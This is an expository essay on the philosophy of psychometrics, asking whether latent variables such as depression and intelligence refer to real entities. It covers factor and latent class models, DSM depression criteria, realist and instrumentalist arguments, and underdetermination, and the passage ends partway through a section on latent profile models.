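# Whether latent variables in psychiatric and psychological models refer to real entities

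## Latent variables and how a diagnosis is modelled

A latent variable is a variable in a statistical model that researchers infer from variables they can observe. Psychologists and psychiatrists treat intelligence, extraversion and major depression as latent variables. To measure intelligence, a psychologist gives people a set of test items and explains the pattern of right and wrong answers by supposing that people differ in something that all the items draw on. A psychiatrist who attributes a patient's sleeplessness, fatigue and guilt to depression reasons in much the same way. Realists hold that a latent variable stands for something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, while instrumentalists treat it as a tool for summary and prediction.

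The observed variables are called indicators. An indicator may be an answer to a questionnaire item, a score on a subtest or a clinician's rating of a symptom. The construct is the psychological attribute that the researcher means to study, and is distinct from the variable in the model. According to *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* (Bollen, 2002), people have properties such as self-esteem, theories relate those properties to one another, and the variables in a model represent the properties without being identical to them. So a model can contain a latent variable labelled "self-esteem" that represents something else, or nothing. Bollen also warns against equating "latent" with "impossible to observe". Temperature, for example, was arguably a latent variable until someone built an accurate thermometer.

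### The one-factor model

Charles Spearman published the first model of this kind in 1904. He had noticed that scores on a variety of mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that one underlying entity, general intelligence, explained what the scores had in common. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, write the model as one equation for each indicator:

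Xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ

Xᵢ is a person's score on item i, and η (eta) is that person's value on the latent variable. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly the item depends on η. The last term, eᵢ, combines measurement error with any causes that affect only this item. In the simplest version, the researcher standardizes the items and the latent variable to each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and assumes that the errors are independent of η and of each other.

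The correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. It equals the average, over people, of (λ₁η + e₁)(λ₂η + e₂). Every term containing an error averages to zero and η² averages to one, so only λ₁λ₂ remains.

Suppose that three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Items 1 and 2 then correlate at 0.56, items 1 and 3 at 0.48, and items 2 and 3 at 0.42. A researcher has only these correlations and must work out the loadings from them. To find the loading of item 1, the researcher multiplies the two correlations that involve it and divides by the third. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two items. A squared loading is also the share of an item's variance that the latent variable accounts for, which is 64 per cent for item 1 and 36 per cent for item 3.

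With three items there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the model will fit almost any three positive correlations. With a fourth item, the model can fail to fit. If item 4 correlates at 0.40 with item 1, its loading must be 0.5, so it must also correlate at 0.35 with item 2 and at 0.30 with item 3. Correlations well away from those values are evidence against the model.

All of this rests on local independence, the assumption that the indicators are statistically independent once one holds the latent variable fixed. In symbols:

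P(X₁, X₂, X₃ | η) = P(X₁ | η) × P(X₂ | η) × P(X₃ | η)

Among people with the same value of η, scores still vary because their errors vary, but a high score on item 1 no longer carries information about item 2, and the correlation of 0.56 falls to zero. Bollen also describes a weaker form of local independence, which requires only that the linear association disappear. He notes that local independence rules out direct effects of one indicator on another. If poor sleep makes patients tired, for example, insomnia and fatigue will go together even among people who are equally depressed, which violates the assumption. Researchers cannot test the assumption directly by selecting people with equal values of η, because η is not observed. Van Bork and colleagues point out that the test has to be indirect, through the fit of the whole model to the observed correlations.

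### Reflective and formative models

In the one-factor model the indicators depend on the latent variable. Psychometricians call this a reflective model, and they contrast it with the formative model, in which the dependence runs the other way and the latent variable is a composite of its indicators. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, use dominance and socioeconomic status as their examples. A dominance questionnaire might ask people whether they would like a job with power over others, whether they would make a good military leader and whether they try to control those around them. Dominant people are more inclined to say yes, and on the usual understanding their dominance comes first and leads to the answers. Socioeconomic status, which sociologists put together from income, education and neighbourhood, does not work like that.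 A rise in salary raises a person's status; a rise in status does not reach back and raise the salary. A formative model therefore has a single equation with the latent variable on the left:

η = γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + γ₃X₃ + ζ

The γs (gammas) are weights and ζ (zeta) is a residual.

The direction matters in practice. Indicators that all depend appreciably on one latent variable must correlate with each other, and a researcher with plenty of good ones can drop one and still measure the same attribute. Formative indicators need not correlate. In one of Bollen's examples, the indicators of time spent in social interaction are hours spent with friends, family and coworkers. A person who spends more time with her family may well spend less with her friends. Dropping one of the three indicators changes what is being measured. Bollen adds that a researcher who gets the direction wrong has a misspecified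 model, which cannot match the process behind the data whatever its parameter values, and may draw misleading conclusions from its estimates. Even so, psychologists assume the reflective form in nearly all their measurement.

The two forms also involve different assumptions about what exists. A formative model can be useful, for example for predicting health from income and education together, but Borsboom and colleagues observe that constructing one does not establish that socioeconomic status exists apart from the measurements that compose it.

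### Latent classes

A latent variable can also be categorical. In a latent class model, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced around 1950, the variable divides people into classes, and local independence holds within each class. For example, a quarter of a population might belong to a class whose members each have an 80 per cent chance of insomnia and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of fatigue, while for everyone else both chances are 20 per cent. Across the whole population, 35 per cent of people then have insomnia and 35 per cent have fatigue. If the two symptoms were unrelated, about 12 per cent would have both, but 19 per cent do (0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04). The excess comes entirely from mixing the two classes. Under the model, a person with both symptoms has an 84 per cent probability (0.16 / 0.19) of belonging to the first class.

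De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, argue that a group is a true category only if its members are alike and differ in kind from people outside it. If people within each category vary and the categories differ only in degree, the structure is more like a dimension cut into pieces.

### From symptoms to a diagnosis of depression

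The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which lists for each disorder the symptoms that a patient must have. Its fifth edition is DSM-5, and a revision of the text appeared in 2022 as DSM-5-TR. For major depression there are nine symptoms:

- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure (anhedonia)
- a change in weight or appetite
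- insomnia or sleeping too much
- physical agitation or slowing
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A patient needs at least five of them during the same two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood or loss of interest. The manual also sets conditions about distress and other possible causes, but these do not affect the arithmetic below.

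The rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms. There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine symptoms (126 with exactly five, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine), but 29 of these don't qualify because they include neither core symptom (21 with five of the other seven symptoms, 7 with six and 1 with all seven). *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) cites a study in which Zimmerman and colleagues found 170 of the 227 combinations among 1,566 psychiatric outpatients.

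The figure depends on treating each of the nine criteria as one symptom, although several combine different complaints and some combine opposites. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues count 10,377 combinations if the compound symptoms are split into their parts. They also say that two people with the diagnosis may have no symptom in common. That is possible only after the splitting, because any two sets of five criteria drawn from nine must share at least one. But two patients can meet the same criterion with opposite symptoms. For example, one patient may have depressed mood, insomnia, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration, while another has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a day, has no appetite, moves slowly and thinks about death. Both qualify for the diagnosis, and the only criterion they share is disturbed sleep.

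Once the clinician has settled which symptoms are present, the DSM's symptom rule gives a yes or a no, with nothing left to estimate. A patient with five symptoms, including the core symptom of depressed mood, meets the rule, but a patient with six symptoms and no core symptom does not.

A severity score instead adds up ratings of symptoms. Tolentino and Schmidt (2018), in *DSM-5 Criteria and Depression Severity*, compare the all-or-none rule with the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, on which a clinician rates 17 items for a total between 0 and 52. In their study, a total of up to 7 meant no depression, 8 to 16 mild depression, 17 to 23 moderate depression, and higher totals severe depression. On a plain count of symptoms, the patient with six who fails the DSM rule scores higher than the patient with five who passes it. *Depression sum-scores don’t add up* reports that researchers routinely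 use cutoffs on such scales to decide whom to enrol in a study. Fried and Nesse (2014), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, note that adding up symptoms assumes that all patients with the diagnosis have a similar condition.

A third approach is to fit a latent variable. The researcher estimates loadings from the data of many patients and gives more weight to indicators with high loadings. In the three-item example above, the best weights are roughly in the ratio 2.2 to 1.4 to 0.9. This weighting helps only slightly. By a formula that Bollen gives, the squared correlation with the latent variable is 0.74 for the plain sum of the three items and 0.77 for the best weighted sum. Adding items helps more, and the plain sum of ten items with loadings of 0.7 reaches 0.91.

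These figures hold only if the model is true of the data. Borsboom and colleagues stress that a weighted sum is just a function of observed scores, and that treating it as an estimate of something latent requires assuming that a process like the one in the model produced those scores. For depression, even the number of latent variables is debatable. Tolentino and Schmidt cite work by Elhai and colleagues in which a two-factor model fitted the DSM criteria better than a one-factor model, with one factor for mainly bodily symptoms and the other for symptoms such as low mood and worthlessness.

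It is unclear whether the DSM criteria call for a formative or a reflective model. In a footnote, Borsboom and colleagues called this question interesting and neglected. Taken literally, the criteria look formative, since having enough of the symptoms makes someone a case. Yet clinicians commonly say that a patient cannot sleep *because* she is depressed, which suggests a reflective model. *Psychometric perspectives on diagnostic systems* (2008) distinguishes four readings, in which a disorder is a convenient grouping of symptoms, a latent class, a latent continuum or a network of symptoms that cause one another.

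*Antirealism Will Not Save the DSM From Empirical Inadequacy* quotes a passage from the DSM-5-TR introduction stating that there is "no assumption that each category of mental disorder is a completely discrete entity". The passage also makes no assumption that people with the same diagnosis are alike in all important ways, and clinicians are expected to be able to diagnose borderline cases only as a matter of probability. The stated reasons for keeping categories are that they are useful in the clinic and compatible with the International Classification of Diseases, the system that health services use for coding. The disclaimer covers only sharp boundaries, so it leaves open whether something without them, such as a continuous liability to depression, produces the symptoms.

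Do variables such as depression, intelligence and extraversion refer to real things that cause the symptoms and answers researchers infer them from, or are they tools for summarizing and predicting those observations? What evidence could decide between the two?

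## Realism and instrumentalism about latent variables

When a psychologist fits a one-factor model to an intelligence test, "the latent variable" can mean either η, a symbol in the model's equations, or the number the psychologist later calculates for each person, usually a weighted sum of item scores. Borsboom and colleagues call these the formal and the operational latent variable, and note that neither is really hidden. But a psychologist who reports the weighted sum as an estimate of someone's intelligence seems to mean neither the symbol nor the sum. Realists and their opponents disagree about what else, if anything, the term could refer to.

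### The positions

The realism already described is entity realism. An entity realist about intelligence thinks that people differed in it before anyone devised a test. Realism about theories is a stronger view, on which a theory is true or false depending on whether it matches the world. One can hold the weaker view without the stronger one. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of a researcher who assumes that intelligence is normally distributed. The distribution cannot be exactly normal, because the number of people is finite. A realist about intelligence can admit that this part of the theory is false and still believe in intelligence. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright holds a similar view in physics. She accepts that electrons exist but regards theories about them as idealizations. It is hard to make sense of the reverse position, that a theory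 is true but the things it describes do not exist. Realists usually also claim that the entity causes the observations and that this is how researchers learn about it.

Constructivists regard a latent variable as a product of the human mind that need not exist apart from measurement. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who developed a view of this kind, holds that science aims at empirical adequacy, meaning agreement between a theory and what people observe, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

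Operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927, is stricter than instrumentalism. It holds that a concept means the same as the set of operations that measure it. "Intelligence" would then mean only the procedure that leads to a score on, say, the Stanford-Binet test. Instrumentalists need not accept this definition, since they judge a latent variable only by how well it predicts or how well it reduces data to a few numbers. Instrumentalism has a long history, and *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* describes how Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger influenced later accounts of "useful fictions" in the explanation of behaviour.

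A researcher can be a realist about some variables and an instrumentalist about others. A sociologist, for example, can be an instrumentalist about socioeconomic status and a realist about dominance. The fact that a variable is latent is also not evidence against its being real. In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, Hood (2008) imagines a town that has no rulers to measure height with, so a researcher has to infer adolescents' height from their weight and shoe size. Height is a latent variable in that study, but it is just as real as it is in places where people can measure it with a ruler.

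### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

In the 1940s, psychologists who studied learning often made no distinction between "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities". MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought these were two different ideas, and they used electricity to illustrate the difference. To say that a wire has a certain resistance is to say how much current will flow through it at a given voltage. An electron, by contrast, is supposed to be a thing, and statements about electrons go beyond any list of the observations that support them. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed keeping the name "intervening variable" for concepts like resistance and calling concepts like the electron "hypothetical constructs".

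Their main example from psychology was Clark Hull's theory of learning. Hull defined an animal's "habit strength" as a product of four terms. Each depends on something the experimenter can measure: the number of rewards, their size, the delay before they arrive, and the interval between the stimulus and the response. MacCorquodale and Meehl take the term for the number of rewards, N, and name it "cumulative reinforcement":

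cumulative reinforcement = 1 − e^(−iN)

The constant i sets how fast learning levels off. If i is 0.1, for example, cumulative reinforcement is 0.63 after ten rewards and 0.86 after twenty. For MacCorquodale and Meehl, asking whether cumulative reinforcement really exists amounts to asking whether the animals' responses strengthen with N along this curve. An experiment can answer that, and then there is nothing further to find out. The theorist also chooses which terms to name. Hull's four terms can be grouped in 15 equivalent ways, and the only reason to prefer one to another is convenience.

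At a constant temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays the same. A physicist can derive this law by supposing that the gas consists of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, but the law could hold even if there were no particles. The truth of the observed laws is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the truth of claims about a hypothetical construct such as these particles, whereas it is both necessary and sufficient for claims about an intervening variable. MacCorquodale and Meehl used the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's phrase "surplus meaning" for the part of a hypothetical construct's meaning that the observations do not cover. When they asked whether such a construct existed, they meant the word in the ordinary sense in which Singapore exists.

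MacCorquodale and Meehl worried most about concepts that are introduced as shorthand and later treated as real things. A psychoanalyst might harmlessly introduce "libido" as a general term for a person's basic strivings, but later describe it as flowing, being dammed up, returning to earlier channels and turning into anxiety. Libido is then a hypothetical construct, and the description requires something in the nervous system that behaves this way. MacCorquodale and Meehl note that the nervous system contains no pipes with fluid in them, though they allowed that some undiscovered neural process might turn out to have the right formal properties. They did not object to unobservable entities as such, only to introducing one without saying so and to believing in one that neighbouring sciences give good reason to reject.

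The meaning of "major depression" can shift in the same way. If the phrase is only a name for having enough of the nine DSM symptoms, then a patient who has them has major depression, and there is no further fact to be right or wrong about. But when a clinician explains the patient's sleeplessness by her depression, the phrase has surplus meaning, because a set of symptoms that includes sleeplessness can't cause the sleeplessness.

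*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) blurred the distinction. Cronbach and Meehl asked what a psychologist must show to claim that a test measures an attribute when no single outcome, such as a school grade or a psychiatrist's rating, can serve as the standard. They defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. They warned readers of the 1948 paper not to suppose that such attributes must be physiological, and said they had no space to work out how their constructs related to the earlier distinction. In practice, their method covers both kinds of concept. They write that factors "may or may not be weighted with surplus meaning". A psychologist who calls factors "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof, while another may treat them as a convenient frame of reference and prefer whichever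 ones support the most inferences.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the system of laws that connects it to observations and to other constructs. One of their examples shows that constructs involve guesswork even when no hidden entity is assumed. A psychologist builds an intelligence test from seven subtests, including vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and reaction time. Four of them correlate, and the psychologist concludes that intelligence is skill with words. The psychologist has to revise this conclusion when a block-design test with mimed instructions turns out to depend strongly on the same factor. The construct only summarized which tests go together, but it still implied a prediction about untried tests, which turned out to be wrong.

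Nomological networks are rarely well developed. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is only when they know all the laws involving it. Borsboom thinks that most of what psychologists call a nomological network is better described as "nomological sketchwork". If so, the question of whether a construct exists may have no clear answer, because the sketch does not specify what would count as finding it.

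### Four things "real" can mean

People who say that depression is real may be making stronger or weaker claims. The weakest, which instrumentalists accept, is that depression scores predict other outcomes. A total score on a depression scale might predict who will be off work next month, but so might a score that combines debts, age and distance from the office.

Another claim is that the data contain a stable pattern. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing. The one-factor model can meet this standard. Twelve questionnaire items have 66 correlations, and if the model fits, 12 loadings are enough to recover them all. This saving doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It also leaves open what produces the correlations. A pattern that recurs across samples is more than a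 fiction, though it need not be a hidden quantity inside people. Sensible instrumentalists could put much of what they want to say about depression in Dennett's terms.

Most realists about latent variables have a stronger claim in mind, that the variable causes its indicators. Borsboom and colleagues think this claim is defensible for differences between people, but much less so for processes within one person. They admit that even for differences between people the explanation may be circular, because researchers usually have no way of identifying a latent variable apart from the indicators it is supposed to explain.

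The philosopher Ian Hacking set a higher standard for believing that something is real. He was convinced that particles such as electrons and positrons are real because physicists could spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge, and so could use them to investigate something else. Borsboom and colleagues doubt that many latent variables in psychology would meet this standard. A drug may well lower a patient's total score on a depression scale, for example, but it could do so by improving her sleep and appetite separately. To show that the drug manipulated depression itself, researchers would have to show that it acted on the latent variable and that the symptoms changed as a result.

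### An argument from how psychologists use the model

Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that the standard measurement model makes consistent sense only on a realist interpretation. They based their argument on what psychologists must be assuming when they use the model, rather than on evidence about any particular attribute. Some of their premises are much stronger than others.

One premise is that a measurement can be wrong only if there is a true value. Suppose a psychologist tests John and Jane, finds that John's weighted sum is higher, and tentatively concludes that he is more intelligent. This might be a mistake, and the model can be used to calculate how often such mistakes occur. With three items that have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best weighted sum puts two randomly chosen people in the wrong order about 16 per cent of the time, if everything is normally distributed.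 For John and Jane to be in the wrong order, each must have a true position. Borsboom and colleagues quote the test theorist Samuel Messick, who held that anyone who thinks they could be wrong must think there is something to be wrong about: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist."

They make the same point about estimating a loading or any other parameter, since estimating means aiming at a true value. They argue that treating probability as degree of belief, as Bayesians do, does not avoid this, because a Bayesian spreads a total probability of one over the possible values of the parameter and so starts out certain that it has one of them.

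Estimation needs a target, but the target does not have to be a hidden attribute. John and Jane's true order might be the order in which they would finish on a test of a thousand similar items. A short test can get that order wrong, just as a poll can get an election wrong. Cronbach and Meehl's psychologist also made a mistake that involved no hidden entity. A realist will ask what makes the thousand items similar. If they are similar because they all depend on one latent variable, the target is a hidden attribute after all. If they are similar because test-writers judge their content to be alike, the target is a fact about behaviour. So this premise rules out little besides the view that a latent variable is just the observed score.

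The next premise is that only realism gives psychologists a reason to choose a reflective model over a formative one. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either, and Borsboom and colleagues think that psychologists choose the reflective model because they already take attributes such as dominance to be real. They also argue, rightly, it seems, that a variable cannot cause people's answers if it is only a composite of those answers. A constructivist who interprets the arrows from a latent variable to its indicators as causal faces this objection.

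Hood (2013), in *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, objects that a reflective model is a hypothesis, and that proposing a hypothesis does not commit anyone to believing that the entities in it exist. A doctor can order a malaria test without thinking that the patient has malaria. This objection seems decisive against the premise if "realism" means a belief that the latent variable exists. A weaker commitment remains, because the doctor must at least think that malaria is the kind of thing a patient could have.

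Borsboom and colleagues have a stronger argument against operationalism. If a concept means the operations that measure it, then in a test with items a, b and c, a and b together measure one variable, while b and c together measure another. The three items therefore cannot all measure the same thing. This follows from the definition rather than from data, so an operationalist cannot even state the claim that several items share one dimension. Adaptive testing raises the same problem. Different people answer different questions and the psychologist places them all on one scale, but an operationalist would have to say that they had been measured on different variables.

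Some psychometricians accept a version of this consequence. They regard latent variables only as summaries of the data, so it does not worry them if a new set of items produces a somewhat different latent variable. But they then need some other reason for comparing people across tests, and MacCorquodale and Meehl had already suggested where one might come from. A physicist can determine the strength of an electric current from the silver it deposits or from the deflection of a needle. The agreement between the two methods is a fact about the world that no definition could guarantee. Likewise, if two sets of items rank people similarly, a psychologist can report that they agree and use them interchangeably, without taking a view on what explains the agreement. The premise therefore refutes strict operationalism, but an instrumentalist who treats the shared dimension as an empirical regularity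 can accept it.

The instrumentalist must instead explain why anyone should weight the items as the model recommends. Those weights are the best ones for estimating η, and an instrumentalist doesn't believe in η. To predict sick leave, the obvious choice is the weights that predict it best, and these could be quite different. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that an instrumentalist has only ad hoc grounds for preferring one set of weights to another. They also repeat the philosopher Grover Maxwell's old complaint that instrumentalists have no explanation of why a predictive device works.

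This premise is too strong. "It predicts best" is a good defence of a set of weights, and "it recovers the most correlations from the fewest numbers" is a good defence of the loadings. Neither requires a hidden entity. The premise does show that an instrumentalist has no special reason to prefer a latent variable model to other ways of reducing data. Borsboom and colleagues say that principal components analysis, which simply looks for efficient weighted sums, seems better suited to data reduction. In a footnote they say they think data reduction is very important, and that calling it ad hoc is no criticism of it.

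Their last premise is about truth. When researchers test how well a model fits, they calculate how likely the data would be if the model were true. Psychometricians often remark that no model is exactly true, but Borsboom and colleagues answer that this remark is itself realist, because a model can be misspecified only if there is a correct specification. A constructivist could try replacing "true" with "empirically adequate", but a model with one latent variable can sometimes fit exactly as well as a model with two correlated ones. Assuming that either model is adequate then means assuming that both are, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. Borsboom and colleagues find this unenlightening, though they concede that it need not bother someone who never took the variables to be real. They say they have shown only that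 realism is the natural interpretation, "not that it is the only interpretation".

### How much belief the practice requires

Hood tries to keep what is right in the argument without requiring belief in the entity. He defends what he calls minimal epistemic realism, the thesis that hypotheses about unobservable entities can in principle be justified. He finds this commitment in three research activities: choosing between models, estimating people's abilities, and moving from the study of groups to the study of individuals. His example of model choice is a paper by Arthur Jensen and Li-Jen Weng, who used several methods to check the robustness of *g*, the general factor of intelligence. Hood argues that testing a hypothesis about *g* would make little sense if one thought that no result could ever support it. He goes further on estimating abilities, which he says does require believing that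 the abilities exist.

Peterson (2017), in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, thinks even this is too much. In his view, researchers need only suppose that data can justify a belief in a model's empirical adequacy. When they estimate an ability, they need only think that the ability might exist. His main argument uses answers from 1,200 people to 12 questionnaire items about their needs at work for autonomy, competence and good relations with colleagues. One common rule for deciding which loadings count keeps all 12 items, four for each need. Under a more sensitive rule, which some statisticians recommend for large samples, half the items load on more than one factor. Dropping them leaves two items for each need. When Peterson tested both versions, the longer one scored 0.946 and the shorter one 0.998 on a standard index of fit, where 1 is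 perfect and 0.9 is the usual minimum. Both also passed on three other indices.

Peterson argues that good fit does not justify believing that a model is true. If it did, the data would justify belief in both models. But the models are incompatible, so believing one implies disbelieving the other. The data would then justify both believing and disbelieving the same model, which is absurd. Believing that both models are empirically adequate creates no contradiction, because incompatible models can both agree with the observations.

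Peterson's argument has two problems. First, Hood claims that justification is possible in principle, so he can say that when the evidence is tied, it has not yet justified either belief. A detective with equally strong evidence against two suspects should not conclude that guilt can't be proved. Second, the models in the example don't obviously conflict. If the 12-item model is true, then a model with the same three factors and the same loadings is true of the six items that remain. Peterson counts the models as incompatible because one defines each factor by four items and the other by two. But treating a factor as defined by its items assumes operationalism from the start. A realist would say that both questionnaires measure the same three needs, one of them with more questions. Peterson's argument would be stronger if it used some of the many models that do conflict.

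Hood asks why Jensen and Weng would use a reflective model if they cared only about fit, since formative models can also fit the data. Peterson answers that they may choose it because it explains why people's answers differ, and that an explanation need only be an empirically adequate answer to a "why" question. When several models are adequate, researchers choose between them on practical grounds, such as how long the questionnaire takes to complete.

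Peterson is probably right about someone who only wants to describe or predict answers, but it is harder to agree with him about someone who wants to intervene. Suppose that a reflective and a formative model of depression fit equally well. If the reflective model is true, a treatment that acts on depression itself should improve all the symptoms that depend on it. If the formative model is true, depression is only a composite of the symptoms, and a treatment can act only on those symptoms. A psychiatrist choosing a treatment therefore has to care which model is true, and the models' fit to existing questionnaires will not help to decide.

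### Commitment and existence

None of this shows that intelligence or depression exists, as Borsboom and colleagues explicitly say. One can accept that a model fits without believing in its latent variable. To infer from the fit that the variable exists, one would have to argue that it is the best explanation of the data, and such arguments are weak when many different models explain the same data. Borsboom and colleagues claim only that anyone who estimates a latent variable is assuming that it exists, and this assumption may be false.

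They compare the assumption that a latent variable exists to the assumption of random sampling. Researchers rarely draw a truly random sample, but they routinely analyse their data as if they had. They could likewise analyse test scores as if a latent variable had produced them. This form of realism is surprisingly close to instrumentalism, since an instrumentalist also uses a model without claiming that what it describes exists. But a realist thinks the assumption is true or false, so evidence against it would matter even if the model kept predicting well.

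Hood (2008) concludes that psychometric practice requires treating abilities as real, whatever philosophy a particular psychometrician professes, and that this commitment is harmless and productive. Yet he denies that *g* is a cause at work inside individuals, and says that it makes sense only as a relation between them. He isn't necessarily saying that *g* is unreal. Maul, Torres Irribarra and Wilson, in *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement*, treat relations as attributes that one might measure. Their example is weight, which depends on both an object's mass and the local gravity. But a relation between people is unlikely to be what makes one of them give a particular answer.

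### Concept, variable and attribute

Other critics think that before asking whether a latent variable refers to something, researchers should check whether they have distinguished the concept, the variable in the model and the attribute of the person. Michael Maraun, who draws on Wittgenstein, argues that what counts as dominance depends on the rules for using the word. If he is right, researchers cannot discover what dominance is through factor analysis, just as they could not discover what "bachelor" means by surveying unmarried men.

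As Peterson reports the argument, Joel Michell holds that an attribute must have a quantitative structure before anyone can measure it, and that psychological attributes, if they are quantities at all, are not ones that agree-or-disagree scales can measure. Length has a quantitative structure partly because the lengths of two rods add up when the rods are laid end to end. Nobody has shown that extraversion has a structure of this kind. Michell has called psychometrics a "pathological science". Hood replies that the research practices he examined do not show the disregard for evidence that this phrase suggests. His reply may clear psychometricians of bad faith, but it does not show that psychological attributes are quantities. In 2025 critics were still making a related complaint, that psychologists have refined their statistics and mistaken the result for measurement.

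These objections reveal a gap in the 2003 argument that has nothing to do with instrumentalism. Even if its premises are all correct, and estimating η makes sense only if η stands for something, it doesn't follow that η stands for depression. It might stand for general distress, or for a tendency to agree with gloomy statements. A psychologist who had labelled it "depression" would then be right that it stands for something but wrong about what. MacCorquodale and Meehl's standard for existence at least suggests how to find out. They wanted a hypothetical construct to fit with what is known from other sciences, and a psychologist's label for a factor doesn't by itself establish that fit.

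More recent work has tried to find common ground in causation. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, observes that psychological measurement remains widely used in research and society despite severe criticism throughout its history. He approaches this puzzle from a minimal causal condition that he expects both critics and defenders of such measurement to accept. This seems a more promising starting point than the assumptions built into estimation, because a claim about causes has consequences beyond questionnaire responses.

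## Why a well-fitting model does not show that its variable exists

A one-factor model can fit people's answers to a depression questionnaire even if depression does not cause those answers, because quite different processes can produce answers that fit the model equally well. Psychologists who think depression does cause the answers usually cite the model's fit in support. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that indefinitely many theories can explain any given set of data. In statistics, one can sometimes prove that two models are indistinguishable on a certain kind of data. Although Borsboom and colleagues are realists, they use such proofs to argue that good fit does not imply that a latent variable exists. If one does exist, fit does not settle whether it is a continuum or a set of categories.

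### Coin tosses as test answers

Georg Rasch's model of 1960 applies to items that people get either right or wrong. It gives each person an ability, B, and each item a difficulty, D. As *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* sets it out, the probability of a right answer is:

P(right) = e^(B − D) / (1 + e^(B − D))

A person has a 50 per cent chance of getting an item right if their ability equals its difficulty, and a 73 per cent chance if their ability exceeds its difficulty by 1.

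In 1978 Robert Wood had people toss coins and treated the results as answers to test items. The Rasch model fit these answers perfectly because it allows every person's ability to equal every item's difficulty. Each answer then has a probability of one half and is independent of the others, as with tosses of a fair coin.

A psychologist who mistook the tosses for answers could estimate people's abilities from them. About one person in twenty gets eight or more heads from ten coins. For someone with exactly eight, the usual estimate of ability is 1.39 above the difficulty of the coins, which implies an 80 per cent chance of heads on the next toss, although the real chance is still 50 per cent.

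In *Wood's coin-tossing article*, a post to a measurement mailing list, Bramley (2011) described repeating the exercise as a simulation. The fit was good again, but the software also calculated a reliability of zero, meaning that the differences between people's scores were pure noise. Bramley concluded that good fit is necessary for a meaningful scale but not sufficient. A routine reliability check would therefore identify the problem with the coin data, but it would not reveal whether a reliable test's scores have a different cause from the one the psychologist has in mind.

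### A latent variable for any set of yes-or-no answers

Local independence is a weak condition for yes-or-no variables, so finding a latent variable that satisfies it is not much of a discovery. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that for any finite number of yes-or-no variables, a latent variable that makes them independent exists if and only if they have a joint distribution, which is a single consistent set of probabilities for every combination of answers.

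The proof constructs the variable. Suppose a psychiatrist records whether each patient has insomnia, fatigue and guilt, which gives eight possible patterns. We can define a variable with eight values, one for each pattern, and give every patient the value that matches her pattern. Patients with the same value then have exactly the same symptoms, so among them no symptom carries information about another, and local independence holds.

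A joint distribution always exists when the same patients supply all the ratings, because the psychiatrist can count how many patients show each pattern of ratings. In other settings, there may be none. For example, three yes-or-no variables cannot each be the exact opposite of the other two, so no joint distribution has all three correlations equal to −1. Suppes and Zanotti were interested in quantum mechanics, where certain sets of measurements have no joint distribution and therefore no hidden variable of this kind, a problem that doesn't arise with questionnaires.

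The constructed variable only relabels the data, and Suppes and Zanotti say that its artificiality severely limits its scientific interest. They also give a less contrived example, in which two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.36. One can always define a third variable that correlates at 0.6 with each, and holding it fixed leaves the two uncorrelated, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is possible even if the two correlate because one directly causes the other.

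Local independence by itself therefore places no testable restriction on questionnaire data. A model becomes testable when the researcher also restricts the latent variable, for example to two classes. With three yes-or-no items, a two-class model has seven parameters (the size of one class, and each item's probability of a "yes" in both classes), as many as there are free proportions among the eight response patterns. With four items, it has nine parameters and there are fifteen free proportions, so the model can fail. Other restrictions can also make a model testable. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* includes a theorem that, under an added symmetry condition, a hidden variable for two yes-or-no variables exists only if their correlation is not negative.

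### Five factors or six types

Even when a restricted model fits, a model with a different kind of latent variable may fit just as well. A latent profile model is a latent class model with continuous indicators, in which the classes differ in their average scores. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof by the statistician David Bartholomew that a latent profile model can produce the same means, variances and covariances as a factor model with one fewer factor than there are profiles.

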